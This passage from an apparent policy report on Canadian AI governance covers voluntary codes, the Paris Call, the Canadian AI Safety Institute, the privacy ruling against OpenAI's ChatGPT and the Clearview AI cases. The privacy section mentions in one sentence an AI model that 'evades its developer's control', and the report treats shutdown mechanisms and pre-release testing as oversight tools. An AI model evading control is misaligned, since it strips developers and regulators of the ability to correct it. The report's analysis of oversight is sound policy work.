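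Some companies may do more than they disclose, especially on security, where secrecy has a purpose. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the promises improved companies' behavior. It does show that companies disclosed doing far less than they had promised, even though they made those promises to the White House amid press attention. There is little reason to expect better from a Canadian code with less publicity.

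### The Paris Call

Canada signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which are not part of the Canadian code, also signed the Call and its safety promises. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

The declaration's text was still changing as governments published it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, adds Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, making nine governments, and omits Japan's Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. It also adds "verification" to the matters on which signatories want quick results.

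In its firmest sentence, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, under those authorities' oversight. No Canadian authority can impose such standards on a frontier developer, so in Canada there are none to comply with. The developers make a weaker promise of their own, to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practice, so a company that already limits outside testers can continue to do so. They also promise mechanisms for shutting down a model, including during training and internal use. The promise about training goes beyond the amended AIDA, which did not cover research and development.

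The signatories only "recognize the value" of better incident reporting and agree to explore whether a new mechanism would help. The declaration sets no deadlines or shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak.

Seven weeks before, Prime Minister Mark Carney had signed a stronger document, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) records that he signed it on 21 September. In it, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Carney and his AI minister, Evan Solomon, have also promoted a "global technology stability board", Global News reported in *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*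 (2026).

Canada therefore supports compulsory tests abroad that its own laws do not require. These positions are easier to reconcile if developers would most likely respond to a strict Canadian law by withholding their products, because a rule shared by many countries would then do Canada less harm than one it enforced alone. Until such a rule exists, Canadians have only the softer November text.

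### The British model and its spread

At the summit Britain hosted in November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced an institute to assess AI models. The British one grew out of a task force with £100 million in public money. Like Canada, Britain has no AI statute. The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising in its manifesto to impose binding rules on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but it has not passed a law to do so. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has had to work by agreement with the companies.

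The British institute did well on that basis. Hemmadi (2024) reported in *U.S., U.K. AI Safety Institutes to jointly develop tests* that by April 2024 eight developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had promised it access to their technology. Late that year the British and US institutes published joint pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. Britain had advantages that most middle powers lack, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and the prime minister had met the heads of the main companies at the summit.

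The safety institute model spread quickly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, eleven governments agreed that their new agencies would share information and research, The Logic reported. Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, France, Kenya and the EU joined the resulting network. India announced an institute in January 2025, and Australia planned to open one in the first half of 2026, according to its Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

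Canada's borrowing from the UK is easy to document. Before its own safety institute existed, Canada signed a deal with the UK that provided for staff exchanges and the use of British computing power. ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* presented the deal as part of a growing network of such institutes. The British institute was only six months old, so Canada could not have known how well it worked. This suggests that Canada was imitating the UK more than learning from its results, although the UK was also offering practical help.

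Several AI safety bodies have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's institute replaced it with "security", the US body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the network is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The US body has continued its work since the change. In 2024, under its old name, it secured access to major OpenAI and Anthropic models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In May 2026 it added access to models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, as Claims Journal reported in *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

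It is hard to measure whether the institutes' work is converging. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) of Japan's institute had five language models rate, from 0 to 5, how similar Britain's research agenda was to nine other documents, including a review of Canada's research program. On the two pairs that human experts also rated, the models' ratings differed from the experts' by one to two points on average, which is too much error to trace one institute's influence on another.

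### What the Canadian institute can do

The Canadian AI Safety Institute is an office inside ISED that relies on other organizations for most of its research. Ottawa gave it C$50 million over five years. The Logic reported that C$27 million of that would go to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research funder that runs grants on the institute's behalf. The National Research Council, a federal laboratory network, handles projects that the government chooses. The table compares the institute with the British one it was modelled on.

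| | Canada | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Funding research, joint tests, guidance | Testing frontier models, research |
| Initial money | C$50 million over five years | £100 million for the task force it grew out of |
| Access to models | Agreement with Cohere on research and testing | Promises from eight developers by April 2024 |
| Published tests | Joint exercises with other institutes | Joint tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models with the US institute |
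| Power to stop a release | None | None |

ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, gives the fullest account of the institute's work. The institute had funded ten small projects through CIFAR, on topics such as misinformation and trustworthy models, and two larger ones, on synthetic evidence in the courts and on AI models' bias against dialects. It had also started thirteen projects with the National Research Council, including work on deepfake detection, autonomous agents and model evaluation. It took part in multilingual tests led by Singapore and Britain, contributing Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, and helped publish test results at the Paris summit of February 2025.

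Multilingual tests matter because safeguards that work in English can fail in another language, and Canada has speakers of all three. But much of the list concerns harms that ordinary applications already cause. The funding is also small. CIFAR's program awarded C$2.4 million in 2025 (Davidson 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*), and the institute gave another C$1 million to a British-led project on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend.

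In June 2026 ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promised C$50 million to expand the institute, partly for "transparent evaluations" of AI models. A month later the institute published its first blog post, on what evaluators should disclose about their tests. The institute's official page, ISED's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, describes research, joint testing and guidance but does not mention any power to demand a model or delay its release.

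The institute's main weakness is its limited access to frontier models. Cohere, a Canadian company, does not make models at the frontier. In June 2026, Canada gained access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security was the body authorized to use it (Reevely and Osman, *Anthropic gives Canada's national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model*, 2026). Canada got access by joining Project Glasswing, which lets selected organizations use Mythos to find security vulnerabilities in their own systems (Global News, 2026). Permission to use a model for defense is different from permission to test whether it is safe to release. The institute has been examining OpenAI's safety protocols, but only after a mass shooting led the minister to request the review.

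Agreements with other institutes might fill part of the gap. Canada signed agreements with Australia in March 2026 and South Korea in July to exchange information on risks and evaluation. The October 2026 deal with Britain looks more useful, because it covers sensitive reporting through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership and the two governments will explore coordinated evaluations. British testers could give Canada information about American models that it lacks the leverage to obtain itself, though how much they can share would depend on each developer's agreement with Britain.

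### The case for soft law, and against it

Speed is the obvious argument for soft law. ISED produced the code in about two months, while AIDA never produced a rule.

A second argument is that developers may share more with a government body that cannot penalize them. If test results could lead to a fine, a company has a reason to test less or write less down. Britain's early access partly supports this view, but the companies also had reason to please a government that was considering a law. Countries with less leverage have obtained less through voluntary requests.

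The argument from expertise is stronger for Canada. A regulator needs people who can interpret a red-team report, and finding and training them takes years. An institute can start hiring and training them before Parliament passes AI legislation.

But a voluntary system leaves out companies that decline to join, which in Canada included most makers of the chatbots Canadians use. Its terms can also change with politics, and the public has no right to keep the old ones. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements with the US center to fit the priorities of President Trump's AI Action Plan.

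Soft measures can also make it easier to postpone binding ones. After Anthropic warned how dangerous Mythos could be, Solomon cited the Canadian institute's capabilities among his reasons for confidence, The Logic reported. At the time, Anthropic was limiting the model to selected US companies. When asked in September 2026 whether AI poses an existential risk, he replied that Canada took all risks seriously and had "already taken a lot of action", and pointed to the institute, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026). Pointing to the institute is a poor answer if it cannot access the models concerned. However, there is no evidence that Parliament would have acted faster without the institute. AIDA had stalled before it opened, and the new government had economic reasons for not reviving the bill.

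### The four questions

The code binds only its 46 signatories, and only by their promise to follow it. Its provisions on serious harm are surprisingly good, covering malicious use, red-teaming and outside audits. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the government receives no reports. Breaking the promise carries no penalty, although a company that advertised compliance it did not practice might face a complaint under the Competition Act, which prohibits misleading claims. By the test used here, the code is surface form, although its content is better than that of many binding rules.

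The Paris Call covers some of the most important companies and applies to training and internal use, where a dangerous model can do harm before customers can use it. But each developer still decides when outside testing is "appropriate", and a signatory that ignores the declaration risks only embarrassment.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute imposes no obligations on anyone, so the first two questions do not apply to it. It partly answers the third, as a public body that could learn to check. It can advise the minister on what it finds, but no statute allows either of them to order a developer to test a general-purpose model or hold back a dangerous one.

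## The Canadian privacy ruling on ChatGPT

On 6 May 2026, sixteen months after AIDA died, four Canadian privacy regulators announced that OpenAI had broken the law in training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. All four relied on statutes about two decades older than ChatGPT, but they disagreed about whether OpenAI had since corrected the violations.

The federal statute, PIPEDA, covers organizations that collect, use or disclose personal information in the course of business. British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec have their own private-sector privacy laws, which largely replace PIPEDA for activity inside those provinces. Because OpenAI's data crossed all these jurisdictions, the federal regulator and the three provincial ones investigated together. Their full reasoning is in the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo,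 LLC* (2026), a report by all four offices.

### How a privacy law reaches a language model

The statutes don't mention AI models, but they apply to personal information, which is information about an identifiable person. A language model's training text contains a lot of it. A developer collects that information when it gathers the text and uses it when it trains the model. If the chatbot's answer to a user includes information about a real person, the developer has disclosed it.

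OpenAI conceded that it did all three, but said the personal information was incidental to its aim of gathering varied text. The regulators replied that a dataset of trillions of words taken largely from the open web holds a great deal of personal information, whether or not the company sought it.

OpenAI also argued that Canadian law could not cover anything it did before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, since it had no office or staff in Canada. The regulators instead looked for a "real and substantial connection" to Canada, and found one because OpenAI had scraped Canadian material, still kept it, and later sold its service to Canadians. Privacy law therefore covered training done abroad before there was a product, which the amended AIDA would not have covered.

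The regulators had less success getting evidence. OpenAI refused to let them examine its systems, citing security and confidentiality. They worked from the company's written answers, interviews with its employees and their own tests of the chatbot between November 2023 and May 2024.

### Appropriate purpose

A company may handle personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. To apply this rule, the federal office considers how sensitive the information is, whether the company has a genuine need, and whether the practice meets that need. It also considers whether a less invasive method would work as well at similar cost, and whether the benefits justify the loss of privacy.

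The regulators accepted both building a chatbot and using customers' conversations for fine-tuning as legitimate purposes. Fine-tuning is the later stage of training in which a developer adjusts how a model responds. OpenAI had used only a small share of the conversations, detached them from user accounts and removed some identifying details.

The regulators called OpenAI's collection of scraped data overbroad and found that its benefits did not outweigh the risks to privacy. OpenAI had excluded pirated and adult sites and, from GPT-4 onward, sites that compile personal details about people, but not social media, discussion forums or websites aimed at children.

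OpenAI replied that no less invasive method could produce a capable model. It cited a Google experiment in which a model trained with strong mathematical privacy guarantees did about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The regulators answered that during the investigation OpenAI had itself built a tool that masks personal details before training. In their view, this showed that a better method had been available all along.

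That is the weakest step in their argument, since a tool finished years later does not prove that OpenAI could have built it in time for GPT-3.5. But the finding can be supported without it, because OpenAI was already removing some categories of website and could have excluded children's sites without a new tool.

### Why implied consent failed

More than 99 percent of the pre-training data came from crawling public web pages, and OpenAI licensed the rest, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). OpenAI supplied this split, and the regulators could not verify it.

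The proportion determines whom OpenAI could have asked for consent. A news publisher that licenses its archive can promise in the contract that it has the necessary consents, and a chatbot user can read a notice on the screen, but someone whose illness a cousin mentioned on a forum in 2011 has no dealings with OpenAI.

OpenAI therefore relied on implied consent. It argued that the benefits of AI were large, that training required this text, and that notifying everyone who appeared in it was impossible. It had published its policies and let people object.

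Under guidelines from the federal, Alberta and British Columbia offices, a company generally needs express consent if the information is sensitive, if its use falls outside people's reasonable expectations, or if that use leaves a meaningful risk of significant harm. The regulators found that the scraped text included medical details, political opinions and information about children, so implied consent was not enough. They also found that nobody posting a product review years before ChatGPT existed could have expected it to be used to train a chatbot. Many people's information had been posted by someone else.

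OpenAI cited a 2025 Alberta court decision about Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. The judge had written that people who post without privacy settings expect search engines to index what they post. The regulators distinguished ChatGPT from search engines because it composed new text, some of it false, instead of leading users to an existing page, and because most people in 2022 had never heard of such a product.

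The right to object did not help either. Website owners could not block OpenAI's own crawler until August 2023, after the company had collected most of the public data for both models. Individuals did not know about the collection, so they had no reason to opt out.

The statutes have an exception for "publicly available" information, but regulations under each statute define the term narrowly, listing sources such as directories and registries. The regulators concluded that social media posts do not qualify just because anyone can read them.

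The federal, Alberta and British Columbia offices also found that OpenAI lacked valid consent to use customers' conversations, even though that use had passed the purpose test. They found that a single notice when someone opened an account was not enough. Until April 2024, users who switched off training in their settings also lost their chat history. OpenAI reported that only a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out by October 2023, but the regulators did not take this to mean that the rest agreed.

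### Openness and accuracy

OpenAI publicly described its training data in three categories: public information from the internet, licensed information, and information from users and trainers. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia privacy offices found this too vague, because a reader would not learn that an old blog post about them might be included. OpenAI had withheld details of the GPT-4 dataset from its technical report, citing competition and safety. The regulators wanted a clear account of the main types of sources but did not demand a list of every one.

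PIPEDA requires personal information to be as accurate as its purpose demands. Information used to screen a prospective tenant, for example, must be more accurate than information used in a wedding speech. In OpenAI's tests in nine subject areas, including history, math and code, GPT-4 was 70 to 80 percent accurate and GPT-3.5 scored about 19 points lower. OpenAI objected that those tests did not measure the accuracy of statements about people. But it had never run a general test that did, although ChatGPT had generated false accusations of bribery and sexual harassment against real people.

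OpenAI has since published such tests. Without web access, a group of its later models answered 41 percent of questions about people correctly on average, with a range of 15.5 to 70 percent. A version of GPT-5 had an error rate of 3.7 percent when writing biographies of notable people without web access, and 1 percent with it. These tests differ too much to show progress, but OpenAI reported that GPT-5 made less than a fifth as many factual errors as an earlier model when both were run on the same tests.

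### Access, deletion and retention

Canadians may ask a company what it holds about them and have mistakes corrected. ChatGPT users could download their account data, but some of it came in a file format that most people cannot read. OpenAI would search its training data only for details it could tie to one person, such as an email address. Someone with a common name would learn only whether that name appeared.

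Deletion is harder because a trained model has no entry for each person. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights, and each adjustment depends on earlier ones. OpenAI said it therefore could not remove one person's influence afterward. Instead, it added the person's name to a blocklist that stops ChatGPT from printing those names, and filtered the name out of future training. The regulators accepted that blocking might be the only practical remedy, but found that OpenAI had failed in its duties because it acted only when it could match the information to the person asking.

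OpenAI released both models without a finished policy on how long to keep personal information. It kept the raw scraped data for as long as it needed the data to train further models, which set no real limit. The data could include pages that their authors had since deleted.

### Accountability

The last test is whether a company has the policies and staff to meet the other duties. The regulators found that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without measuring how accurately it described people or deciding how long to keep their data.

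The regulators quoted an OpenAI cofounder who told a magazine that the company's biggest worry before launch was the model's tendency to make things up. OpenAI released the model after "limited evaluations" suggested that it did somewhat better than its rivals. The company argued that the regulators should not rely on the remark. They replied that it showed OpenAI had known about the risks and gone ahead without the processes to manage them.

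### One set of facts, four regulators

Each office then had to decide whether OpenAI's later changes had fixed the violations. "Conditionally resolved" means the regulator found a violation but accepted the company's remedies, provided the company carries them out.

| Regulator | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Conditionally resolved | New safeguards and greater public awareness can now support implied consent |
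| British Columbia and Alberta | Unresolved | Their statutes set conditions for unstated consent that scraping does not meet |
| Quebec | Conditionally resolved on purpose, individual rights and accountability; unresolved on consent and retention; no finding on openness or accuracy | OpenAI could not document consent, and chats fed training by default |

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* lists only consent as unresolved in Quebec, but the full report adds retention.

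The federal office concluded that OpenAI may rely on implied consent for future models. PIPEDA does not spell out when consent can be implied, so the office had room to interpret it. It reasoned that far more people now know how companies train chatbots, that OpenAI's filter removes much of the private information, and that the law must allow for free expression and commerce. It also cited a 2025 Supreme Court decision that lets old statutes adapt to new technology.

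An obvious objection to this reasoning is that a company can help create the expectations that later excuse it. The public became familiar with AI training largely because OpenAI and its competitors had released products built that way. The federal office's best defense is that public awareness was only one factor. It also required the filter, and OpenAI had retired the models it trained without one.

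The privacy commissioners of British Columbia and Alberta had less freedom. Under their provinces' laws, people can consent without saying so if they voluntarily give an organization their information for a purpose, which in British Columbia must be obvious, or if they fail to object after the organization notifies them. People whose pages a crawler copied have done neither. Both commissioners' offices concluded that OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain" consent for the scraped data. Better filtering does not change that, although both offices declined to rule on models they had not examined.

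In Quebec, a company generally needs a person's consent to collect their personal information from someone else. The province's regulator found that OpenAI had not checked whether the people whose information it scraped had consented, or whether children under 14 had a parent's permission. It was more lenient than the other regulators about account holders, whom it thought OpenAI had informed well enough. But since September 2023 Quebec law has required the most private setting to be the default, and ChatGPT used conversations for training unless the user switched this off.

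### What OpenAI changed and what it promised

OpenAI disputed the findings and maintained that it complied with the laws in most respects. It had nevertheless made several changes by the time the regulators published:

- It retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and said that it had not built its current models on either.
- It used its new filter, which masks details such as private individuals' names and phone numbers, on scraped data, licensed data and conversations.
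- It adopted a formal policy on keeping and deleting personal data, and criteria for retiring old training datasets.
- It added web search with links to sources, and a way to block a single false detail about a public figure without blocking everything about them.

The filter for personal details matters most. OpenAI reported that it caught 98 to 99 percent of the personal details in a public set of test texts, after the company had tuned it on a small part of that set. By the company's measure, 3 to 6 percent of what the filter flagged was a false alarm. The regulators report no outside confirmation of these results, and web pages are messier than test texts.

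The company also made dated promises:

| Due | Promise |
|---|---|
| 6 May 2026 | Publish and promote a blog post for Canadians on how it uses their data |
| 6 August 2026 | Explain its training sources in more detail; warn people using ChatGPT without an account, before their first message, that it may train on their chats |
| 6 November 2026 | Provide readable data exports and explain how to challenge them; confirm safeguards for retired datasets; test a block on the names and birth dates of public figures' minor relatives |
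| Every three months until complete | Report progress to the regulators with evidence |

OpenAI published the blog post, according to a spokesperson in Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*. The August and November deadlines have also passed. Anyone can check the warning on ChatGPT's front page, but only OpenAI and, through its reports, the regulators can see the data safeguards. The company did not promise to publish those reports.

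OpenAI's commitments also fall short of the regulators' original recommendations. The regulators had asked OpenAI to stop collecting from sources heavy in personal information, including social media and forums, to test ChatGPT's accuracy about people, and to display a prominent, permanent notice of the result. The commitments include neither an end to that collection nor such a notice. The federal office still judged that the commitments met the intent of its recommendations.

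### Italy, Europe and the Canadian reasoning

Italy acted first, at the end of March 2023, when its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting training data on such a scale, told people too little about how it used their data, produced false information about them and did not check users' ages. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and ways for people to object to the use of their data.

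Canada's federal privacy commissioner announced an investigation on 4 April 2023, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation*. The timing and the overlap in complaints are weak evidence that Italy's order influenced Canada. The commissioner's office gave a Canadian's complaint as its reason for investigating, and its full report never mentions Italy. The overlap could also have arisen because both authorities were responding to the same product under laws with shared roots in the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines.

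Canadians may also have benefited from Italy's action. In April 2023, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users, including those in Canada, a setting that kept new conversations out of training. If pressure from Italy prompted the change, it was a small de facto Brussels effect, though OpenAI could have had other reasons.

The regulators did cite other European material, noting that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, had weighed similar factors in its 2024 assessment of OpenAI. On openness, they observed that their demand for a general summary of training data appeared to match the EU AI Act. In both cases they based their conclusion on Canadian statutes and court decisions and used the European reference as further support.

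The closest link is the recommendation to stop collecting data from social media and forums, which cites a 2024 opinion of the European board. OpenAI's commitments omit this recommendation, among others.

Quebec's rule on default settings also has a European counterpart, in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. But Quebec's regulator traced the principle to Ann Cavoukian, who set it out in 2011 as Ontario's privacy commissioner.

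### Slow, weak and limited to personal information

The investigation took three years. By the time the regulators published their findings, OpenAI had retired both models and released GPT-5.5, which the regulators had not tested. OpenAI made many of its changes while the inquiry was open, so the delay was not entirely wasted. It is hard to say how many of those changes it would have made without the inquiry, because European authorities were examining the same practices.

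The federal office can only make recommendations. To force a company to comply, it has to go to the Federal Court, which can take years. The Federal Court ruled on its dispute with Facebook in 2023, and the Federal Court of Appeal ruled in 2024. The Supreme Court heard the case in March 2026 but had not ruled when the OpenAI findings appeared.

The three provincial offices can issue orders but issued none in this report. British Columbia and Alberta found that OpenAI lacked the consent their laws require, but for now they have joined the other offices in monitoring its promises. The privacy half of Bill C-27 would have given the federal commissioner power to issue orders, so the weak enforcement is partly another result of the stalled bill. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, federal commissioner Philippe Dufresne (2026) said that current laws apply to AI but need modernizing.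 Any new powers would have to come through legislation such as Bill C-36.

Privacy law also covers only part of what can go wrong. The regulators mentioned that language models could help criminals carry out cyberattacks, but they did not test for it, and they wrote that harms beyond privacy were outside their mandate. A model that gives instructions for making a weapon or evades its developer's control breaks no privacy rule unless it also mishandles someone's data. Journalists asked Dufresne whether companies should have to warn the authorities about dangerous users. He called that "a separate issue" that Parliament might take up, Narcity reported.

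PIPEDA does better than the voluntary code on the first of the four questions because it binds OpenAI whether or not the company agrees. Its duties address real harms, such as false accusations and leaked medical details, but not mass-casualty ones. Regulators can check compliance, though in this case OpenAI denied them access to its systems and they published their findings without it. OpenAI's failure to comply led to a negotiated list of improvements.

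### Whether privacy duties change the model

Privacy law affects more than notices and settings. A filter applied before pre-training changes what the model learns, and a duty to be accurate gives a developer a reason to measure and reduce false statements. OpenAI now publishes results on how often its models get facts about people wrong. The regulators went further in their accountability finding, faulting OpenAI for releasing a product with a known defect before properly testing for it. That finding comes close to creating a duty, under a law that doesn't mention AI, to evaluate a model before release.

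A developer that can find and mask phone numbers in trillions of words of training data could use the same engineering to look for material on pathogens or weapons and leave it out, which would serve safety more directly. But a privacy commissioner has grounds to ask only for the removal of personal information, and in this case had to rely on OpenAI's own account of how well it did that.

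## Clearview AI and Grok before regulators in several countries

The four Canadian offices that ruled on ChatGPT had jointly found in February 2021 that Clearview AI, a US company that sells facial recognition to police forces, had broken Canadian privacy law. Regulators in Australia, Britain and several EU countries judged the same conduct, which makes Clearview a good test of whether a ruling in one country has any effect in another. The sexualized images that the chatbot Grok produced in early 2026 are a second test, involving a company with far more customers to lose.

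### How much a foreign ruling counts

A court's decision binds the parties and the courts below it. Elsewhere it is at most persuasive, meaning a judge may adopt its reasoning or ignore it. This is true even between Canadian provinces, so a judge in Vancouver can disagree with one in Edmonton until the Supreme Court of Canada settles the point. Similarly, an Italian finding against a company gives a Canadian commissioner no new powers and proves nothing in a Canadian investigation.

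Penalties are even harder to enforce in another country than a regulator's reasoning is to reuse there. Courts in the United States and many other countries generally refuse to collect fines for a foreign government, though they will often enforce private debts. A regulator that fines a company with no local office or bank account therefore depends largely on the company's willingness to pay.

Regulators can save effort by investigating together and sharing evidence, with each then applying its own statute. The four Canadian offices did this with Clearview, and the Australian and British regulators opened a joint investigation of the company in July 2020. One country's order can also have effects abroad if the company responds by changing its product everywhere. This is the de facto Brussels effect, with another country in the EU's place.

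### One company, many verdicts

Clearview's software crawls public websites and copies every face it finds, along with the page title, link and other details. An algorithm converts each face into a set of measurements. When a police officer uploads a photograph, the software returns the faces with the closest measurements and links to the pages they came from. The database grew from about three billion images to 30 billion by 2023, and Clearview did not ask anyone in it for consent.

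| Regulator | Finding | Sanction | What Clearview did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: federal, British Columbia, Alberta, Quebec | February 2021: no consent and no appropriate purpose | Joint recommendations, then binding orders from the three provinces in December 2021 | Left the Canadian market in July 2020, refused the other recommendations and challenged all three orders |
| Australia | October 2021: collected sensitive data without consent and by unfair means | Order to stop collecting and to delete; no fine | Appealed, then withdrew the appeal in August 2023 |
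| Britain | May 2022: broke EU and UK data protection law | Fine of £7,552,800 and an enforcement notice | Appealed; the courts were still considering jurisdiction in October 2026 |
| Italy, Greece, France | 2022: no legal basis for collecting the data | €20 million each and orders to stop and delete; France added €5.2 million in 2023 | Did not show France that it had complied |
| Netherlands | September 2024: illegal database | €30.5 million, with further penalties if it continued | Called the decision unenforceable |

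The regulators agreed on nearly every important point, but this is weak evidence that they influenced each other, because they were examining the same product under laws with similar principles. The sanctions differ mostly because the statutes give regulators different powers. European regulators can impose fines, while Canada's federal commissioner cannot even issue orders (Thompson and Macklin 2026, *BC Court of Appeal affirms extraterritorial reach of BC privacy law*).

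The European fines come to about €96 million on paper. Clearview has no office in the EU, and the regulators have had little success making it obey. The Czech journalist Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, treats the company as a test of Europe's tools for enforcing privacy rights and judges that the test is going badly. In Australia, the privacy commissioner decided in August 2024 not to take further action against Clearview.

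Clearview told Canada that it could not obey. According to Thompson and Macklin, it was willing to stay out of the country for another 18 months but claimed that nobody could tell from photographs alone which people were Canadian. The claim has some merit, since a face does not show nationality and few of the images include a location. However, Clearview had already agreed, in a lawsuit in Illinois, to take steps to stop collecting the faces of that state's residents and to block searches of those it held. When British Columbia's commissioner asked why it could not do something similar there, the company said it could not and gave no reason.

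### A connection without an office

Clearview also argued that provincial law did not apply to it. Three judges of the Court of Appeal for British Columbia rejected that argument on 18 February 2026 in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026). Under the Canadian constitution, a province can regulate an outsider only if the outsider has a "real and substantial connection" to the province. Judges assess the relationship between the province, the subject of the law and the company, and whether applying the law would be fair to the company and respect other governments' authority. The connection need not be the strongest one, so several places can regulate the same conduct.

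The judges treated Clearview's conduct before and after July 2020 separately. Before then, Clearview had marketed its software to organizations in British Columbia, and it did not dispute that this gave the province authority over it at the time. It argued that this authority ended when it left. The judges disagreed, because a company could otherwise escape an investigation by leaving halfway through.

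Clearview had no customers in the province after July 2020 but kept collecting images of faces there. It relied on a 2004 Supreme Court decision about music downloads, which had considered the locations of the content provider, the server, the intermediaries and the end user. Justice Iyer, writing for all three judges, gave those locations less weight than they had twenty years earlier, since people can now upload and download from anywhere.

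Clearview said its crawler ignored location, so any faces from British Columbia were incidental. Justice Iyer concluded instead that a company that needs faces from around the world, and says it cannot exclude any place, depends on access to every place. The judges also considered the importance of privacy, which Canadian courts call a quasi-constitutional right. If Clearview were correct, any company that scraped personal information worldwide would be immune from domestic privacy law.

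Clearview replied that on this reasoning one photograph of one person would bring a company under the province's law. The judges answered that this case concerned the systematic, commercial collection of billions of images. That settles Clearview's case but leaves it unclear when the law covers smaller collectors. Developers of general-purpose models have less reason to doubt that it covers them, since they train on much of the public web. The law firm Guild Yule (2026) thought the decision should worry companies that train AI on British Columbians' content. The privacy commissioners used the same connection test against OpenAI three months later.

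The company also worried that many governments would regulate it at once, each in its own way. The judges quoted a 2023 Supreme Court decision on securities fraud that described overlapping regulators as "a feature, not a flaw". The comparison is reasonable when every regulator wants the same thing, as with fraud, but it would be less helpful if one country ordered a developer to delete data that another required it to keep.

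The judges also upheld the order that Clearview make "best efforts" to stop collecting British Columbians' faces and to delete those already in its database. Clearview argued that the phrase was too vague to enforce, but the judges replied that regulators often use it in privacy cases and that Clearview now had to discuss with the commissioner what it could do. On 20 April 2026 the company asked for permission to appeal again, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's case record, *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026).

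The judges relied very little on foreign rulings here. They cited only one, the 2023 Australian tribunal decision on Clearview, as a source for the figure of 30 billion images. They got the tribunal's name wrong and did not mention that it had faced the same question of jurisdiction and had also decided against Clearview. The Illinois lawsuit mattered more, as evidence of what the company could do. Clearview did not explain why it could not repeat the measures it took in that case, which helped persuade the judges that the commissioner's order was reasonable.

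### Public photographs and free expression in Alberta

Alberta's commissioner issued a similar order. Clearview lost there too, but it won on one point that could matter more to AI developers than to Clearview.

Alberta's version of the exception for "publicly available" information covered publications, "including, but not limited to, magazines, books, and newspapers". The commissioner interpreted this as excluding social media. In May 2025 Justice Feasby of the Court of King's Bench found that interpretation reasonable, but held that under it the rule violated the guarantee of free expression in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Sookman (2025) reproduces the main steps of the court's reasoning.

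Clearview had to show that its activity was expressive. The judge accepted that copying images with a bot can be protected when it is part of a process that conveys meaning to someone, such as producing search results. The government could still justify limiting that expression under a four-part test. The rule had to have an important goal, serve that goal, restrict expression no more than necessary, and do more good than harm. Clearview conceded that the rule met the first two parts.

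The rule failed the others because it also applied to ordinary search engines such as Google. It depended on where information came from, regardless of what a company did with it, so a search engine needed the consent of every person whose details it indexed. The judge could see no justification for that. People who post without privacy settings generally expect search engines to find their posts, and Albertans rely on search engines to find information and express themselves. The commissioner pointed out that websites can opt out of Google's index, whereas Clearview offered no such choice, but the consent rule covered both companies.

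Justice Feasby struck out the words about magazines, books and newspapers, so "publication" in Alberta now means something a person has intentionally made public. This did not help Clearview, which still had to meet the separate test of appropriate purpose. He upheld the finding that mass identification for profit failed that test.

Sookman concludes that developers with a reasonable purpose could probably train AI on public posts without consent under Alberta's law, and arguably under PIPEDA. Lifshitz (2025), in *Clearview AI v. Alberta*, is more cautious and warns that the ruling does not give developers free rein to reuse public data for intrusive ends. Both readings fit the judgment, because it shifts the dispute from whether people consented to whether the purpose was reasonable. The commissioners investigating OpenAI accepted that building a chatbot was a legitimate purpose but found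 the scraping too broad, so a developer with a legitimate purpose could still lose for collecting too much data.

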